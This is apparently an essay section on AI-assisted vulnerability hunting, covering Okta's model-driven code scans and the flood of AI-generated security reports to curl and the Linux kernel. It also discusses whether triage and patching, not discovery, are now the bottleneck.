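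The identity company Okta had models search hundreds of its own repositories, in several languages. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels) describes two approaches that ran in parallel. In one, GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview scanned the code on their own, using four different workflows. In the other, security engineers directed the agents towards particular areas, such as complicated login flows. The engineer-directed searches gave the best results and found problems that the unguided agents may have missed. Engineers often followed up an agent's report that was wrong as described and found a real vulnerability nearby.

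Guillardoy and Nickels don't say how many vulnerabilities each approach found or how many hours the engineers spent, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The engineers also knew the code, unlike an outside auditor. As at Trail of Bits, the models overrated severity, for example by assuming that a service was open to the internet when it wasn't. People manually triaged every finding that might deserve a CVE, and triage, reproduction and reporting took many weeks.

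No one in these cases tested the experts without the model, or the model without the experts, with the same time and money. According to all the accounts, the combination works well, but they come from companies with early access to the models, and two come from the partners in a joint campaign.

### The work that reports create

AI-assisted reports to curl went from worthless to useful in about a year. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Invalid reports were long and detailed, and disproving one could take hours. One included debugging output for functions that don't exist (Open Source Security, *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg*, 2025). Curl had paid about $86,000 for 78 vulnerabilities over six years. It ended the payments on 1 February 2026 because of the junk reports (Stenberg, *High-Quality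 Chaos*, 2026).

Then the junk reports stopped and the total number of reports rose. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of the same post, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16% and says that nearly every report shows signs of AI use. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on them. For each one he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and write an advisory. His wife had become worried about his working hours, and he was concerned for the rest of the team.

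The better reports didn't reduce the workload, since a plausible report takes longer to deal with than an obviously absurd one, and a correct one also needs a fix. The work did improve curl. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release in May, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more for October. One of those was serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. The Mythos scan had found only one vulnerability before all this, so it clearly hadn't found everything in the code.

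The kernel went through the same change. Reports to its security list first rose to about ten a week, and the increase was all AI slop, according to Tarreau, whom Willison quotes. By early 2026, several reports arrived each day and most were correct, so more maintainers had to be brought in to handle them. Different people also began reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained that people were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug had been fixed a month earlier. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day, so the project treats such bugs as public knowledge. Reporters must write to the responsible maintainers, keep the report short and include a reproducer that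 they have tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026).

The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000, starting with Linux 7.0. TechSpot reports that most are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers dealt with some by deleting code, including a whole subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone standard. The increase comes mostly from people finding old bugs faster, so it does not mean that the kernel got worse.

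Much of the extra work has little to do with security. The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches his group had handled for Linux 7.3 were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. He wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed" (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, 2026).

Companies with paid security teams seem to have coped better. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed reported vulnerabilities as quickly as before, even though they disclosed more than twice as many. The study counts only the flaws that firms chose to disclose, so it would miss any backlog of undisclosed ones.

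### Is finding bugs now the cheap part?

Trail of Bits concludes that finding bugs has become the easy part, and that it takes more work to confirm them, judge their severity, write a patch that a maintainer will accept and coordinate its release. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues that patching, rather than discovery, is now the bottleneck. Both companies sell or promote tools for that later work, but the curl and kernel maintainers, who have no such interest, describe the same shift.

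The opposing view is that a report becomes a finding only once someone has checked it, so the cost of finding bugs includes the cost of checking reports. If 15% to 16% of the reports curl receives are vulnerabilities, its team has to read six or seven for each one. Assuming two hours per report and $100 per hour of skilled work, checking costs about $1,300 per vulnerability. That happens to be close to the $1,279 in model costs that OpenAI paid per privilege-escalation flaw in Linux. Whoever runs the model pays only to produce the reports, and volunteers check them.

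How much human work a reported bug still needs depends on its type. Out-of-bounds writes have become easy to find because a sanitizer can confirm them, leaving little doubt except about their severity. A crash seldom confirms a missing lock or an extra reference, so someone who knows the code must repeat much of the analysis to confirm the report.

Even confirmed bugs then have to wait for someone to fix them. In a later tally of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits lists 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 472, and fixes for another 207 were under review. The remaining 1,376 confirmed issues, about two thirds of the total, had no patch.
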